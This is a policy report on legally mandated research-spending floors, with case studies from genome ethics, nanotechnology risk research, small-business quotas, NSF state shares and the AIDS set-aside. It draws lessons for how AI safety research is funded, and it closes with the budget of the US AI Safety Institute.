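Since 1993, federal law has reserved at least 5 percent of a genome research budget for work on the ethical and legal problems that genetics raises. In 2008, a House committee drafted a 10 percent minimum for research on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology, but dropped it before the House voted. Both minimums are closer to an AI safety floor than those for farm or aviation research, because they were meant to fund research on harms from the same technology that the rest of the money promoted. The genome rule has protected grants for three decades, but not the independence of the group that advised on them.

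### From Watson's pledge to the 5 percent law

NIH and the Energy Department began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to map and sequence human DNA. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) put its expected length at 15 years and its cost at about $3 billion. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led NIH's part. In October 1988, in reply to a reporter's question at a press conference, he set aside 3 to 5 percent of the budget for studying the project's effects on society. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he decided this alone. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said.

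Research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics, known as ELSI, covered discrimination by employers and insurers, the privacy of genetic information, and the history of eugenics, which American states had used to justify sterilizing people by force. NIH's genome center initially gave ELSI research 3 percent of its budget and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The Energy Department gave 3 percent, after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials in 1989 that setting money aside would signal whether to take the department seriously.

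NIH was already spending 5 percent when Congress made that the legal minimum in June 1993, so the law kept the share from falling but did not raise it. The rule was originally section 287c of title 42 of the U.S. Code and has been section 285s since 2007. It requires the director to make "not less than 5 percent" available for "reviewing and funding proposals" on ethical and legal issues, including patents.

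Congress also allowed the director to go below the minimum on ethical research in a year when too few proposals meet federal review standards, but the director must certify this to a House committee and a Senate committee. The exception spares the institute from funding weak work just to reach a percentage. A director who wanted to spend the money on sequencing instead would still have to certify to Congress that too few proposals met the standards.

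Under the law, the minimum is a share of the amount appropriated for the institute's purposes, which include planning, training and public communication as well as grants. The institute instead calculates it as a share of its extramural budget, the smaller amount it gives to outside researchers.

| Fiscal year | Extramural budget, millions of dollars | 5 percent minimum | Ethics program | Actual share |
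|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 391 | 19.6 | 21 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 405 | 20.3 | 21 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 430 | 21.5 | 22 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 437 | 21.9 | 23 | 5.3% |

The choice of base matters because the institute stays close to the minimum. Its $23 million in 2021 is 5 percent of $460 million. The institute fell short that year if the legal base also includes more than about $23 million for its own laboratories and staff, which seems likely.

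The program did not get more than $1.5 million above the minimum in any of the four years, so the minimum has also worked much like a maximum. The program's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18.9 million in 2016 because the institute's budget grew. It reached $23.5 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The increase since 2016 was 24 percent, slightly less than the rise in consumer prices.

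The 1993 law did not cover the Energy Department's ethics program, which had spent $18.2 million by the end of fiscal 1999, compared with more than $58 million at NIH. The department eventually closed its program, while NIH's continued. This is the best evidence from genomics that the legal minimum mattered, because both programs began as voluntary commitments and only NIH's got a floor. But human genetics is the whole purpose of NIH's genome institute and was a sideline for the Energy Department, which might have lost interest anyway.

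### What the genome money produced

The program created a research field. Dolan and colleagues write that before it began there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociological studies. By September 1991, the genome center had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. In 2020, about two-thirds of the money went to projects that researchers had proposed themselves, and 18 percent of the budget went to training.

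Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Dolan and colleagues credit the field with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers may use genetic information. They also trace a path from ethics research, through a government advisory report, to the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended patents on natural human genes. They have some interest in finding such results, because one of their centers has received money from the program since 2019. The 2008 law also came 15 years after the floor, which makes the program's influence difficult to separate from that of other events in between.

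The earliest policy result is easier to trace. In 1992, a task force on genetic information and insurance sent recommendations to the White House group planning President Clinton's health care reform. The reform failed, but in 1996 Congress barred insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in someone who was not ill. However, the task force belonged to a working group that NIH and the Energy Department funded from their administrative budgets, not from the money the floor reserved for grants.

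Within genomics, the research helped change how scientists treat people and their data. Dolan and colleagues list better consent forms, rules for sharing genomic data, policies for collections of biological samples, advice on when to give participants their own results, and recommendations to stop using race as a biological category. They list no case in which the institute stopped or delayed a line of genetic research because of the ethics program's findings.

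### Whether the ethics program was independent

The working group that ran the insurance task force also advised on grants and set the research agenda. In early 1996, Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned in protest and accused the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone in the group, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission."

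Troy Duster, a sociologist who led the group temporarily, wanted it to be independent of the genome center. He called the split of 95 percent for sequencing and 5 percent for its social consequences absurd, and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins and an Energy Department official then commissioned an outside review. The review found that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body and recommended restructuring the group, and the remaining members resigned. By 1997 the group had stopped advising on grants and developing policy options. The 5 percent rule was in force throughout, and closing the group did not violate it.

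Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events. Collins may have used the review to get rid of a group whose agenda he did not share. Or the review may have moved the group's policy work to where it belonged, since the health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998 and later a broader genetics committee replaced it. The two readings are compatible, and in both the genome institute kept control of the grants.

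Some critics thought the program was never independent of the genome project. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done." The account is secondhand, and Andrews had left in a dispute, but others inside and outside the project also saw the ethics money as a political concession Watson made so he could get on with the science. Bioethicists worried that the grants would make their colleagues beholden to the project, or draw their attention away from the project itself and toward its applications.

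A review in 2000 partly supported the second worry. It found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the program's grants and suggested that NIH's standard type of research grant might be the reason. Dolan and colleagues add that the institute may give less priority to work with no clinical use because it wants genomics to reach the clinic, but they did not review the grants to check this.

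Others complained that the program was academic and had no way to influence decisions. In 1992, a House committee recommended a separate advisory commission, funded partly from the ethics grants. The next year, Congress instead reserved the money for "proposals," which in practice meant grants to scholars. In 2003, the institute's advisers wrote that it had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies." Dolan and colleagues think that agencies outside NIH should make national policy, and that someone should be explicitly assigned to turn the research into advice.

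The ELSI grants have outlasted the commissions. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission ran from 1996 to 2001, its successor ran from 2001 to 2009, and the health secretary's genetics committee ended in 2011. Eric Juengst, who once ran the ELSI program at NIH, called it an "un-commission," open to any American scholar and always close to the science. Boyer and McEwen's *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* describes the program as a political afterthought that gradually became an integral part of the genome project. McEwen was the program's director, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2014), so this is partly a self-assessment. But the program has survived, and the commissions had no guaranteed share of funding.

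### The 10 percent proposal for nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, coordinates research that agencies pay for out of their own budgets. In 2008, thirteen agencies reported a total of about $1.5 billion in nanotechnology research. By then, at least 600 products contained nanoscale materials, including cosmetics and aerosols. Both the shape and the chemistry of these materials affect how they behave, so toxicologists could not assume that a substance known to be safe would still be safe as a very fine particle.

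Bart Gordon, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Technology, circulated a draft bill that reserved at least 10 percent of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's total budget for environmental, health and safety research. At the committee's hearing, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), he said he was thinking of his seven-year-old daughter and of the industry. As a farmer's son, he had seen other countries reject genetically modified grain despite research he considered sound, and he feared that one bad nanotechnology product out of the 600 could discredit the rest.

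That argument also appealed to business. The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, strongly supported the bill as drafted, though the bill also offered companies help with prototypes and commercialization. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had coordinated nanotechnology safety research for the government, made the fullest case for the 10 percent. In testimony on the same bill, Maynard (2008) asked for at least $50 million a year for urgent questions from regulators and industry. The rest of the 10 percent, roughly another $100 million, would pay for more exploratory work on risks. He had built up the $50 million figure from a list of research needs, but he did not derive the 10 percent that way.

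Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist who co-chaired President Bush's council of science advisers, opposed the minimum. He thought it was arbitrary and wanted officials to identify gaps in the research and fund work to fill them. He also argued that nobody could sort projects cleanly into risk research and other research. His most practical objection was that the initiative's coordinating committee did not control any agency's money, so it could not carry out the rule. The agencies' plans for fiscal 2009, in the House Committee on Science and Technology's briefing paper for the hearing, show how much this mattered.

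| Agency | Nanotechnology research, millions of dollars | Risk research | Risk share | 10 percent of agency's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defense Department | 431.0 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 43.1 |
| National Science Foundation | 396.9 | 30.6 | 7.7% | 39.7 |
| Energy Department | 311.2 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 31.1 |
| National Institutes of Health | 225.7 | 7.7 | 3.4% | 22.6 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 110.4 | 12.8 | 11.6% | 11.0 |
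| Environmental Protection Agency | 14.9 | 14.3 | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100.0% | 0.6 |
| Six others | 30.9 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| Total | 1,527.0 | 76.4 | 5.0% | 152.7 |

A 10 percent floor would have doubled planned risk research, but in its summary of the draft, the committee did not say which agencies would have provided the extra $76 million. If each agency had been required to reach 10 percent separately, the Defense and Energy Departments would have supplied about 70 percent of the new money. The two agencies that most needed the results, to regulate pollution and protect workers, already spent nearly all of their small nanotechnology budgets on risk. Maynard recognized this and asked for a way to move money to them from richer agencies, but the initiative had no power to move it.

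Kvamme's council went further and warned that a fixed percentage might reduce research on risks as well as on benefits. The council did not explain how in its summary. Agencies took part voluntarily and decided what to report as nanotechnology, so one possibility is that an agency that disliked the rule could have reported fewer projects, shrinking the total to which the percentage applied.

Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Republican, was also wary. He accepted that agencies should fund risk research but did not want it to take precedence over the initiative's other work or be funded at its expense. When the bill reached the House floor on June 4, 2008, Hall was a lead sponsor and the bill no longer included the 10 percent minimum. Neither he nor Gordon explained the change in the debate, but dropping the minimum was probably one of the concessions that won Republican support. Hall praised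 the bill for leaving agencies flexibility "without being overly prescriptive."

The text in GovInfo's copy of the *Congressional Record* has three weaker protections instead. A White House official would have encouraged agencies to spend enough on risk research and monitored whether they did. Agencies would have written a joint research plan with cost estimates for the next three years. The initiative would have published a database listing every risk project and its funding. The House passed the bill by 407 votes to 6. In *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008), the Environmental Defense Fund applauded the changes to planning.

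The Senate did not act on the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2011), and House members had to start again in January 2009. In the meantime, a National Research Council committee had found that the initiative lacked "an overarching research strategy" for risks, as The Tan Sheet's *Bill Takes Small Step Toward More Nanotech Research, Commercialization* (2008) reported. This undercut Kvamme's position that identified research needs should guide the money, because the committee was saying that the government had not properly identified those needs.

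### How much of the spending was about risk

By the government's figures, risk research grew without a floor, from $37.7 million in fiscal 2006, or 3 percent of nanotechnology research, to about $59 million in 2008 and a planned $76.4 million in 2009, or 5 percent. About two-thirds of the increase planned for 2009 came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose share rose from less than $1 million to $12.8 million. Some of this was probably new work, because the institute was producing the reference samples of nanoscale gold and carbon nanotubes that laboratories need for reliable safety tests. The totals do not separate new work from existing work that had been relabeled.

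Maynard showed how much the answer depended on the definition of risk research. In its 2008 research strategy, the initiative listed 246 projects and put 2006 spending on risk research at $68 million. Maynard's team rated each project's relevance to risk from its published abstract and found only 62 highly relevant. Most of the others were mainly about using nanotechnology, with some bearing on safety.

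| Way of counting risk research in fiscal 2006 | Millions of dollars | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| The initiative's list of 246 projects | 68.0 | 5.2% |
| Research primarily focused on risk, as given in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| Projects on the list that Maynard's team rated highly or substantially relevant | 28.9 | 2.2% |
| Projects on the list that his team rated highly relevant | 12.8 | 1.0% |

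By the broadest count, the government would have met a 5 percent floor in 2006 without funding any new projects, but by the strictest count it would have needed to spend five times as much.

Maynard was campaigning for more money, so he had a reason to prefer a low number, and an abstract is weak evidence of what a laboratory does. But he published his ratings project by project, so others could check them, while the initiative gave no funding figures for individual projects. His inventory also included relevant research that the government had missed, which raised the highly relevant total to $20.4 million. He accepted the government's listing of all 246 projects, since each had some relevance, but objected to its presenting their combined cost as spending on risk.

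Some of the disagreement was about how to do the research. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican physicist on the committee, wanted safety studies built into product development because each material might behave differently. Kvamme's council also wanted research on risks coordinated with research on applications. Combining the two may well produce better science, but it makes a minimum percentage almost impossible to audit, because one grant can pay for both. The Environmental Defense Fund (2007) had asked for a clearer separation between the officials who promoted nanotechnology and those who examined its risks, but said it did not want to isolate the research. Managing risk research separately would at least have given auditors a distinct budget to examine.

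### Comparing the two fields

Both fields reached about 5 percent without a legal minimum. The genome center reached that share in 1991 because Watson had promised the money, and the nanotechnology agencies, by their own count, planned to reach it in 2009 under pressure from Congress. A determined director or an attentive committee can evidently raise a share without a floor. The stronger argument for a floor is that it keeps the share up after that director or committee is gone. The genome institute was still spending 5 percent in 2021, 18 years after the sequencing project ended.

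The nanotechnology figures can't complete that test. The agencies drew up their 2009 plans before the House dropped the 10 percent minimum, so the plans don't show what agencies did once the pressure eased. A fair test would track the share of funding for risk research through the initiative's later budget supplements and rate individual projects as Maynard did.

The two cases would differ greatly even if the figures were complete. One director controls the genome institute's grants and can be held to a percentage of them, while thirteen agencies with different missions shared the nanotechnology total. Watson had also volunteered the money before Congress required it, whereas the president's advisers opposed the nanotechnology floor, and officials who resent a rule have more reason to look for ways around it. The genome program's stability may therefore be partly due to the goodwill that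 made the law possible.

The protected work also differed. Lawyers and philosophers do much of the ethics research in genomics, so it is easy to distinguish from sequencing. Nanotechnology risk research uses many of the same materials, instruments and skills as product research, which makes it easier to relabel product research as risk research. AI safety research is closer to nanotechnology in this respect.

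Toxicology also needs laboratories, so the same percentage buys less of it than of ethics research. Without a floor, agencies planned $76.4 million for research on nanotechnology risks in 2009, more than three times what the genome institute's ethics program received in 2023. Neither percentage was designed to show whether these amounts were enough.

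## What theory and audits say about shifting and relabelling money

The 1993 genome law set a minimum for ethics research that the institute already met, so it added no money at first. A floor changes an agency's spending only if it is higher than the share the agency would have chosen. Even then, officials may be able to meet it by relabelling existing spending.

### A model of a floor

Let *B* be an agency's budget, *s* the share that the agency would spend on the protected work without a rule, and *f* the floor. If *f* is no higher than *s*, the floor does nothing. If it is higher, the agency has to add (*f* − *s*)*B*.

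Congress often applies a floor to only part of a budget, so let *b* be the fraction of *B* in the base. Officials may also count work that does not serve the floor's purpose. If *r* is the fraction of the counted money relabelled in this way, real protected spending is the larger of *sB* and (1 − *r*)*fbB*. Genuine work that the agency would have funded anyway also counts toward the floor, but *s* already includes it.

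The table applies this to a hypothetical agency with a $1 billion budget that, without a rule, would spend 6 percent of it on the protected work.

| Rule | Amount the agency reports, millions of dollars | Real protected spending | Gain from the floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No floor | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 percent of the whole budget | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 percent of a base that leaves out a fifth of the budget | 80 | 80 | 20 |
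| The same base, with a quarter of the counted money relabelled | 80 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row, an auditor who accepts the agency's labels finds full compliance, yet the agency does no more protected research than it would have done without the rule. Congress could raise the floor to compensate. It would need a floor of 16.7 percent to get $100 million of real research from the same base, assuming officials still relabelled only a quarter of the money, but a higher floor gives them more reason to relabel. The size of the budget matters as much as the percentage, because 10 percent of a $600 million budget is only $60 million even with no relabelling.

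The formula assumes that an agency will spend more than the floor if it wants to. But officials may treat the legal minimum as a target, and anyone who wants the money for something else can argue that Congress has already decided how much is enough. Suppose the agency's directors alternate between one who would spend 4 percent and one who would spend 12 percent. Without a rule, the average is $80 million a year. A 6 percent floor raises it to $90 million if the second director still spends 12 percent. If both directors spend exactly 6 percent, the average falls to $60 million.

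The genome institute's ethics spending stayed close to its minimum. This may be an example, or the institute may still have preferred the 5 percent it had chosen itself.

### Whether money stays where Congress puts it

Money given for one purpose is fungible if the recipient can use it to free other money for a different purpose. If the invented agency already spends $60 million on protected work and Congress gives it a separate $50 million for the same work, the agency can use the new fund to pay for $50 million of its existing grants and spend the savings elsewhere. Total spending on protected work then stays at $60 million, even though every dollar of the new fund goes to that work.

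Economists have studied this kind of shifting mainly in federal grants to states. *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight 2000) sets out the standard theory, in which a state's residents divide their income and its federal grants between public services and private goods. They spend the same fraction of each extra dollar on public services whether it comes from a grant or from income. If that fraction is 10 percent, a $100 million highway grant raises highway spending by $10 million, and the state uses the other $90 million to lower taxes. A state can do this only if it would have spent more than the grant on highways anyway. If it would have spent less, the grant forces highway spending up, much as a floor works only when *f* is above *s*.

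Most early measurements contradicted the theory. Knight lists 14 studies that all found grants raised public spending, often dollar for dollar, and by far more than an equal rise in private income did. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because the money stuck where it hit.

Knight suspected that these studies had confused cause and effect. A state that badly wants a road will both lobby for federal money and spend its own. Massachusetts, for example, planned to bury an elevated highway in Boston, and the Speaker of the House, who represented the state, secured federal funds. Between 1991 and 1998 the state spent $6 billion on the project, more than on all its other highways combined. Federal grants and highway spending rose together there, but that does not show the grants caused the spending.

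To separate the two, Knight looked for differences in grants that had little to do with how much residents wanted roads. He used each state's political strength in Congress, including its seats on the transportation committees, the share of its members in the majority party and their average years in office. In the published version, *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002), Knight estimated from data for 1983 to 1997 that an extra dollar of grants raised highway spending by only about 12 cents. States cut their own contributions by nearly all of the rest.

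That result has not held up well. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, first reproduced it with Knight's data. The standard error was 42 cents, so the original estimate could not rule out an effect of 90 cents. The estimate rose to 53 cents when they allowed for national changes from year to year, such as recessions, and to $1.56 when they also extended the data to 2018.

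Political strength proved to be a poor predictor of grants, so estimates that rely on it are unreliable. Leduc and Wilson therefore used the amounts that federal formulas assign to each state, based on factors such as miles of interstate highway and traffic three years earlier. They found that an extra dollar of grants raised highway spending by $1.17 in the same year, and by about $1.30 for each dollar received over six years. In an earlier study of the 2009 stimulus, they had found that states spent roughly $2 on highways for each dollar of grants, though they caution that the recession made that case unusual.

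The evidence on highway grants now favors the flypaper effect. Results for other federal grants are mixed. Leduc and Wilson cite three studies that found that little of the money reached its intended purpose and four that found that nearly all of it did.

States and localities paid 54 percent of the nation's capital spending on highways in 2002, according to GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways*, so they had plenty of their own money to withdraw when federal grants arrived. They mostly did not, which is encouraging for floors. But a highway grant adds money to a state's budget, while a floor only divides money the agency already has. Protected research can then gain only if another program loses, and that program's managers will want the money back every year. Federal highway programs also usually require states to pay part of a project's cost, which may help explain the estimates above a dollar.

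Measurement is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to research. The highway studies counted everything a state spent on highways, whichever fund paid for it, and a state can't easily label school spending as highway spending. An agency measures its compliance with a research floor using labels it assigns itself. The flypaper results therefore apply best to a separate appropriation for a clearly defined activity, such as logistics in Antarctica, and least well to a percentage of an existing budget for a loosely defined kind of research.

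### What a spending rule measures

Money that is not shifted or relabelled can still fund poor research. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. Effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, so a bonus for the measured task pulls effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer should offer a smaller bonus than if the measured task were the whole job, and no bonus if the other task matters enough. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid by students' test scores and so has reason to neglect the students' curiosity and creative thinking.

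Congress measures compliance with a floor in dollars. An official who is $5 million short of the floor in September can meet it by funding any eligible grants worth $5 million, whether they are good or mediocre. The rule secures funding, but the quality of the research depends on people and procedures that the rule does not control.

The comparison with a paid worker is loose. Program officers receive no bonus for meeting a percentage, many of them care about the science, and outside reviewers rate the proposals. If an agency faces no penalty for missing a floor, its officials also have little reason to distort their choices to meet it, but the floor then offers less protection too. If the model applies at all, agencies can be expected to end up close to the required figure, count spending toward it generously, and say little in their compliance reports about what the money achieved.

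### The small business quota

The Small Business Innovation Research program offers the longest record for checking this. Congress created it in 1982, and each agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research must now reserve at least 3.2 percent of that money for small firms. Agencies that spend more than $1 billion must reserve another 0.45 percent for a companion program, which funds small firms working with universities or other research institutions. Agencies committed $4.4 billion through the first program and $662 million through the second in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

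The law sets a precise percentage of a base that is hard to determine. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) explains that the appropriations acts don't show an agency's outside research budget. The money comes from several accounts that also pay for the agency's own laboratories and for things other than research. The law also defines the base as the amount the agency commits during the year, which it knows only when the year is over. An agency that delays spending therefore lowers its requirement temporarily. NSF carried more than $1 billion past September 2026, and if all of it was for outside research, the delay lowered that year's small business requirement by about $32 million.

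According to GAO's *Federal Research*, some program officials were unsure in 1998 whether their agencies calculated the base correctly. In 2014, GAO found that not all agencies had met the requirement. Its next review found that the Small Business Administration, which oversees the program, could not fully determine which agencies had complied in fiscal 2013.

GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) reports that nine of the 11 participating agencies submitted the necessary data for fiscal 2015, and eight of those nine had complied. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Defense Department, by far the largest participant, did not submit the data, so auditors could not check their compliance. SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development, reported at the time that Defense officials said they had "no procedures to capture total extramural R&D obligations"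 and no plans to create any.

In response, the Environmental Protection Agency began collecting the data in fiscal 2018, while the Defense Department proposed in March 2019 that Congress let it use another formula. The department said the change would bring it into compliance with the law without changing the amount it had to spend.

The Small Business Administration's own review of fiscal 2018 was less favorable. SSTI reports that six of the ten civilian agencies did not meet the requirements. Health and Human Services spent 3.18 percent, Education 3.16 percent and Agriculture 3.15 percent, all within 2 percent of the required amount. Transportation spent only 1.75 percent. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency failed because the research totals they gave the Small Business Administration differed by more than 15 percent from those they gave NSF. Six Defense Department components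 also fell short, and the reviewers could not judge two others.

Three results that close to 3.2 percent suggest that officials aimed for the minimum and slightly misjudged the base, rather than trying to evade the requirement. They also suggest that those agencies treated the minimum as the amount to spend, as the model of a ceiling predicts. Agencies that miss the requirement can submit an explanation, which the Small Business Administration includes in its annual report.

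Those reports arrive late. GAO found in each of its first four compliance reviews that the Small Business Administration had not submitted required annual reports. According to GAO, the report for fiscal 2023 was still missing in February 2025. In July 2026, the latest figures were those for 2022. The officials responsible for a shortfall may have left by the time Congress learns of it.

GAO calculated that if Congress applied the percentages to each agency's total research budget, including spending on its own laboratories, agencies would owe considerably more and additional agencies would have to take part. That base would be easier to audit, but several agencies warned that it could leave less for their other research.

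The results of this spending have been harder to establish than the amount. Some members of Congress complain that certain firms depend on repeated awards and bring few products to market. That pattern may reflect the weakness Holmström and Milgrom described, although a firm can also win often because it writes the best proposals. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), published 43 years after the program began, still called for clearer guidance on award data so that agencies could measure outcomes.

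Legal authority for both programs expired on September 30, 2025. Existing awards continued, but agencies stopped inviting proposals and suspended new awards. *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Erin Neal, a lobbyist for firms in the program, as saying that the Defense Department began "threatening" to use the money for other purposes after the funding bills passed in January. Neal's clients stood to gain from a quick renewal, but the threat is plausible, and it suggests that the law, more than habit, had kept the money in place.

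Congress renewed the programs with little opposition. The House vote was 345 to 41, according to *Congress Reauthorizes the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology* (2026), on the news page of IEDC, an association of economic developers. President Trump signed the bill on April 13, 2026, extending the programs through September 2031 with the same percentages, although both competing bills would have raised the main program's share. Kate Hudson of the Association of American Universities told Zhang that universities have historically opposed such increases. Each percentage point added to the small business share leaves less for the other groups that draw on the same research budgets, including universities at NSF, where TIP runs the small business programs.

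### The share for states that win few grants

NSF's floor for states and territories with little research funding is newer and has softer wording. In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress told NSF to give institutions in these places at least 15.5 percent of certain funds in fiscal 2023, rising in steps to 17 percent in 2026 and 20 percent in 2029. A similar minimum for scholarships, fellowships and traineeships rose from 16 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025.

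According to the U.S. Code, the main share is calculated from NSF's money for research and education, minus polar research, operations support and running research facilities. NSF must meet the percentages only "to the maximum extent practicable" and in keeping with its expert review system. If it misses the main target, it must explain why and give Congress a plan to comply the next year. NSF may also count an entire joint award if the lead institution is in an eligible state. A $10 million award led from Idaho would count in full even if $8 million went to partners in California.

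NSF comfortably exceeded the 16 percent minimum in fiscal 2024. Its *Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR) Report to Congress* states that the 28 eligible states and territories received $1,306 million, or 19.6 percent. NSF passed the scholarship test more narrowly, at 18.6 percent against a minimum of 18 percent. For that test, it counted only programs in which it controls the funding, a narrower base than the law's wording suggests.

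The main result also depends heavily on the base. NSF's figures imply a base of about $6.7 billion, but its whole budget that year was $9.06 billion. Roll Call's *Underfunded states to get boost in high tech research money* (2022) reports that the same number of states and territories received about 12.6 percent of the whole budget in 2021, before the law. The table shows the share for both years on both bases. For 2021, the smaller base is calculated as if the law's exclusions had removed the same fraction of the budget as in 2024.

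| Share going to eligible states and territories | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Of NSF's whole budget | 12.6% | 14.4% |
| Of the base in the law | about 17% | 19.6% |
| Legal minimum | None | 16% |

If the estimate for 2021 is about right, these states already had more than the first minimum before Congress set it (in the model, *f* was below *s*), and the requirement would not exceed their old share until it reaches 18 percent in fiscal 2027. The share did rise after the law passed, perhaps because NSF was preparing for the later steps or responding to the attention that came with the rule. But the rise could also have other causes, because NSF's total for 2024 includes one-time money that came with the 2022 law and major research equipment, which Congress funds from an account outside the base.

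The "maximum extent practicable" wording therefore did not affect whether NSF complied in 2024. It would matter in a year when the agency fell short, because NSF could reply that reviewers had not recommended enough proposals from these states. A critic would find that hard to disprove, since NSF decides what is practicable.

NSF's report also gives some evidence on whether quotas pay for weak projects. Universities in the eligible states won funding for 31 percent of their proposals in 2024, against 26 percent for universities elsewhere. One reason is co-funding. When reviewers have recommended a proposal but the responsible directorate cannot afford it alone, NSF's program for these states pays part of the cost. NSF made 298 such awards. If all of them went to universities and none would have been funded otherwise, the success rate in the eligible states would have been 25.5 percent without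 them, almost the same as elsewhere.

So NSF did fund proposals further down its list in these states than in others, but only ones its reviewers had recommended. An agency that rejects about three-quarters of the proposals it receives turns down some good ones. The objection is stronger for a small or new field, which may have few sound proposals left to fund. Congress gave the genome institute an exception for that case.

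The guaranteed state share also weakens NSF's measure of success. The program exists to make research in these states more competitive, and NSF uses each state's share of its funding as evidence of progress. The average share of the five states that joined in 1980 has doubled, from 0.19 percent of NSF's research funding to 0.39 percent. NSF leaves out grants from competitions reserved for these states, which makes the measure more informative. But once the law guarantees the states a rising percentage, a larger share may show only that NSF obeyed the law. An independent measure, such as how often other researchers cite the work, would be less affected.

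### Rigidity and the end of the AIDS share

Even a floor that works perfectly may protect the wrong amount, because the percentage stays fixed as the problem's importance changes. AIDS research at NIH is the clearest case. In the early 1990s, when most patients died soon after diagnosis, NIH and Congress agreed to reserve 10 percent of the agency's budget for the disease, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. The share was a custom that Congress repeated in its instructions to the agency. By 2015 it came to $3 billion a year.

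The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015), a copy of an article from *Science*, describes critics' complaint that AIDS got a larger share of NIH's money than heart disease, which caused far more suffering in the United States. But AIDS killed fewer Americans by then partly because earlier research had produced effective drugs, so a small burden can be a sign that the spending worked. The comparison also reveals little about what the next dollar would achieve. Still, defenders of the 10 percent could derive their figure only from an agreement made in an emergency 25 years before.

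NIH dropped the share in December 2015. Congress had left out its usual instruction the year before. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told advisers that no other disease had a fixed share and that the case for keeping this share was "not a defensible one." The quotation comes from a ScienceInsider report reposted by KNUST, a university in Ghana.

NIH had already begun to reconsider what counted as AIDS research. In August 2015 it published a list of priorities for money reserved for the disease. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* reproduces part of the list, which includes vaccines, better ways to prevent infection, and safer and longer-acting drugs. Research not directly related to HIV infection became a lower priority. NIH then checked grants due for renewal against the new priorities. Collins announced in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research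 to End the AIDS Pandemic* that only projects in the priority areas would be considered for AIDS money.

NIH planned to redirect $65 million of AIDS grants that year, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. That is about 2 percent of the $3 billion. It suggests that the guaranteed share had protected some research only loosely connected to the disease. But NIH had changed its priorities as well as its definitions, so a project outside the new list was not necessarily mislabelled. The full amount was probably larger, because NIH looked only at grants due for renewal.

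Some of the research the floor had protected may have been worth keeping. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that NIH planned to put less emphasis on basic science and more on vaccines and treatments. The new priorities still included basic research that cut across several areas, but a loosely defined share had left more room for it than a strictly defined one did. Tighter definitions reduce relabelling, but they can also exclude research whose use is not yet clear.

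Congress has tried to make the state share less rigid by requiring reviews. NSF must give Congress an analysis of the rule's effects by December 31, 2026, and a second report by the end of 2028 on whether the main percentage is still necessary and practical. The AIDS share had no review deadline and lasted about 25 years.

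## How government AI safety bodies have fared under pressure to do other work

The United States and Britain each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and each removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. The American institute has kept its small budget, but its assigned work has moved toward security testing, it has no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing research. The British institute also took on more security work, but it still funds research on how to keep AI systems from misbehaving. Neither government guaranteed such research a share of its institute's budget.

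### The American institute's budget

The Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, before Congress had funded it. In January 2024, four senators, including Schumer and Young, asked appropriators for $10 million to establish it, according to the law firm Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). That March, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute.

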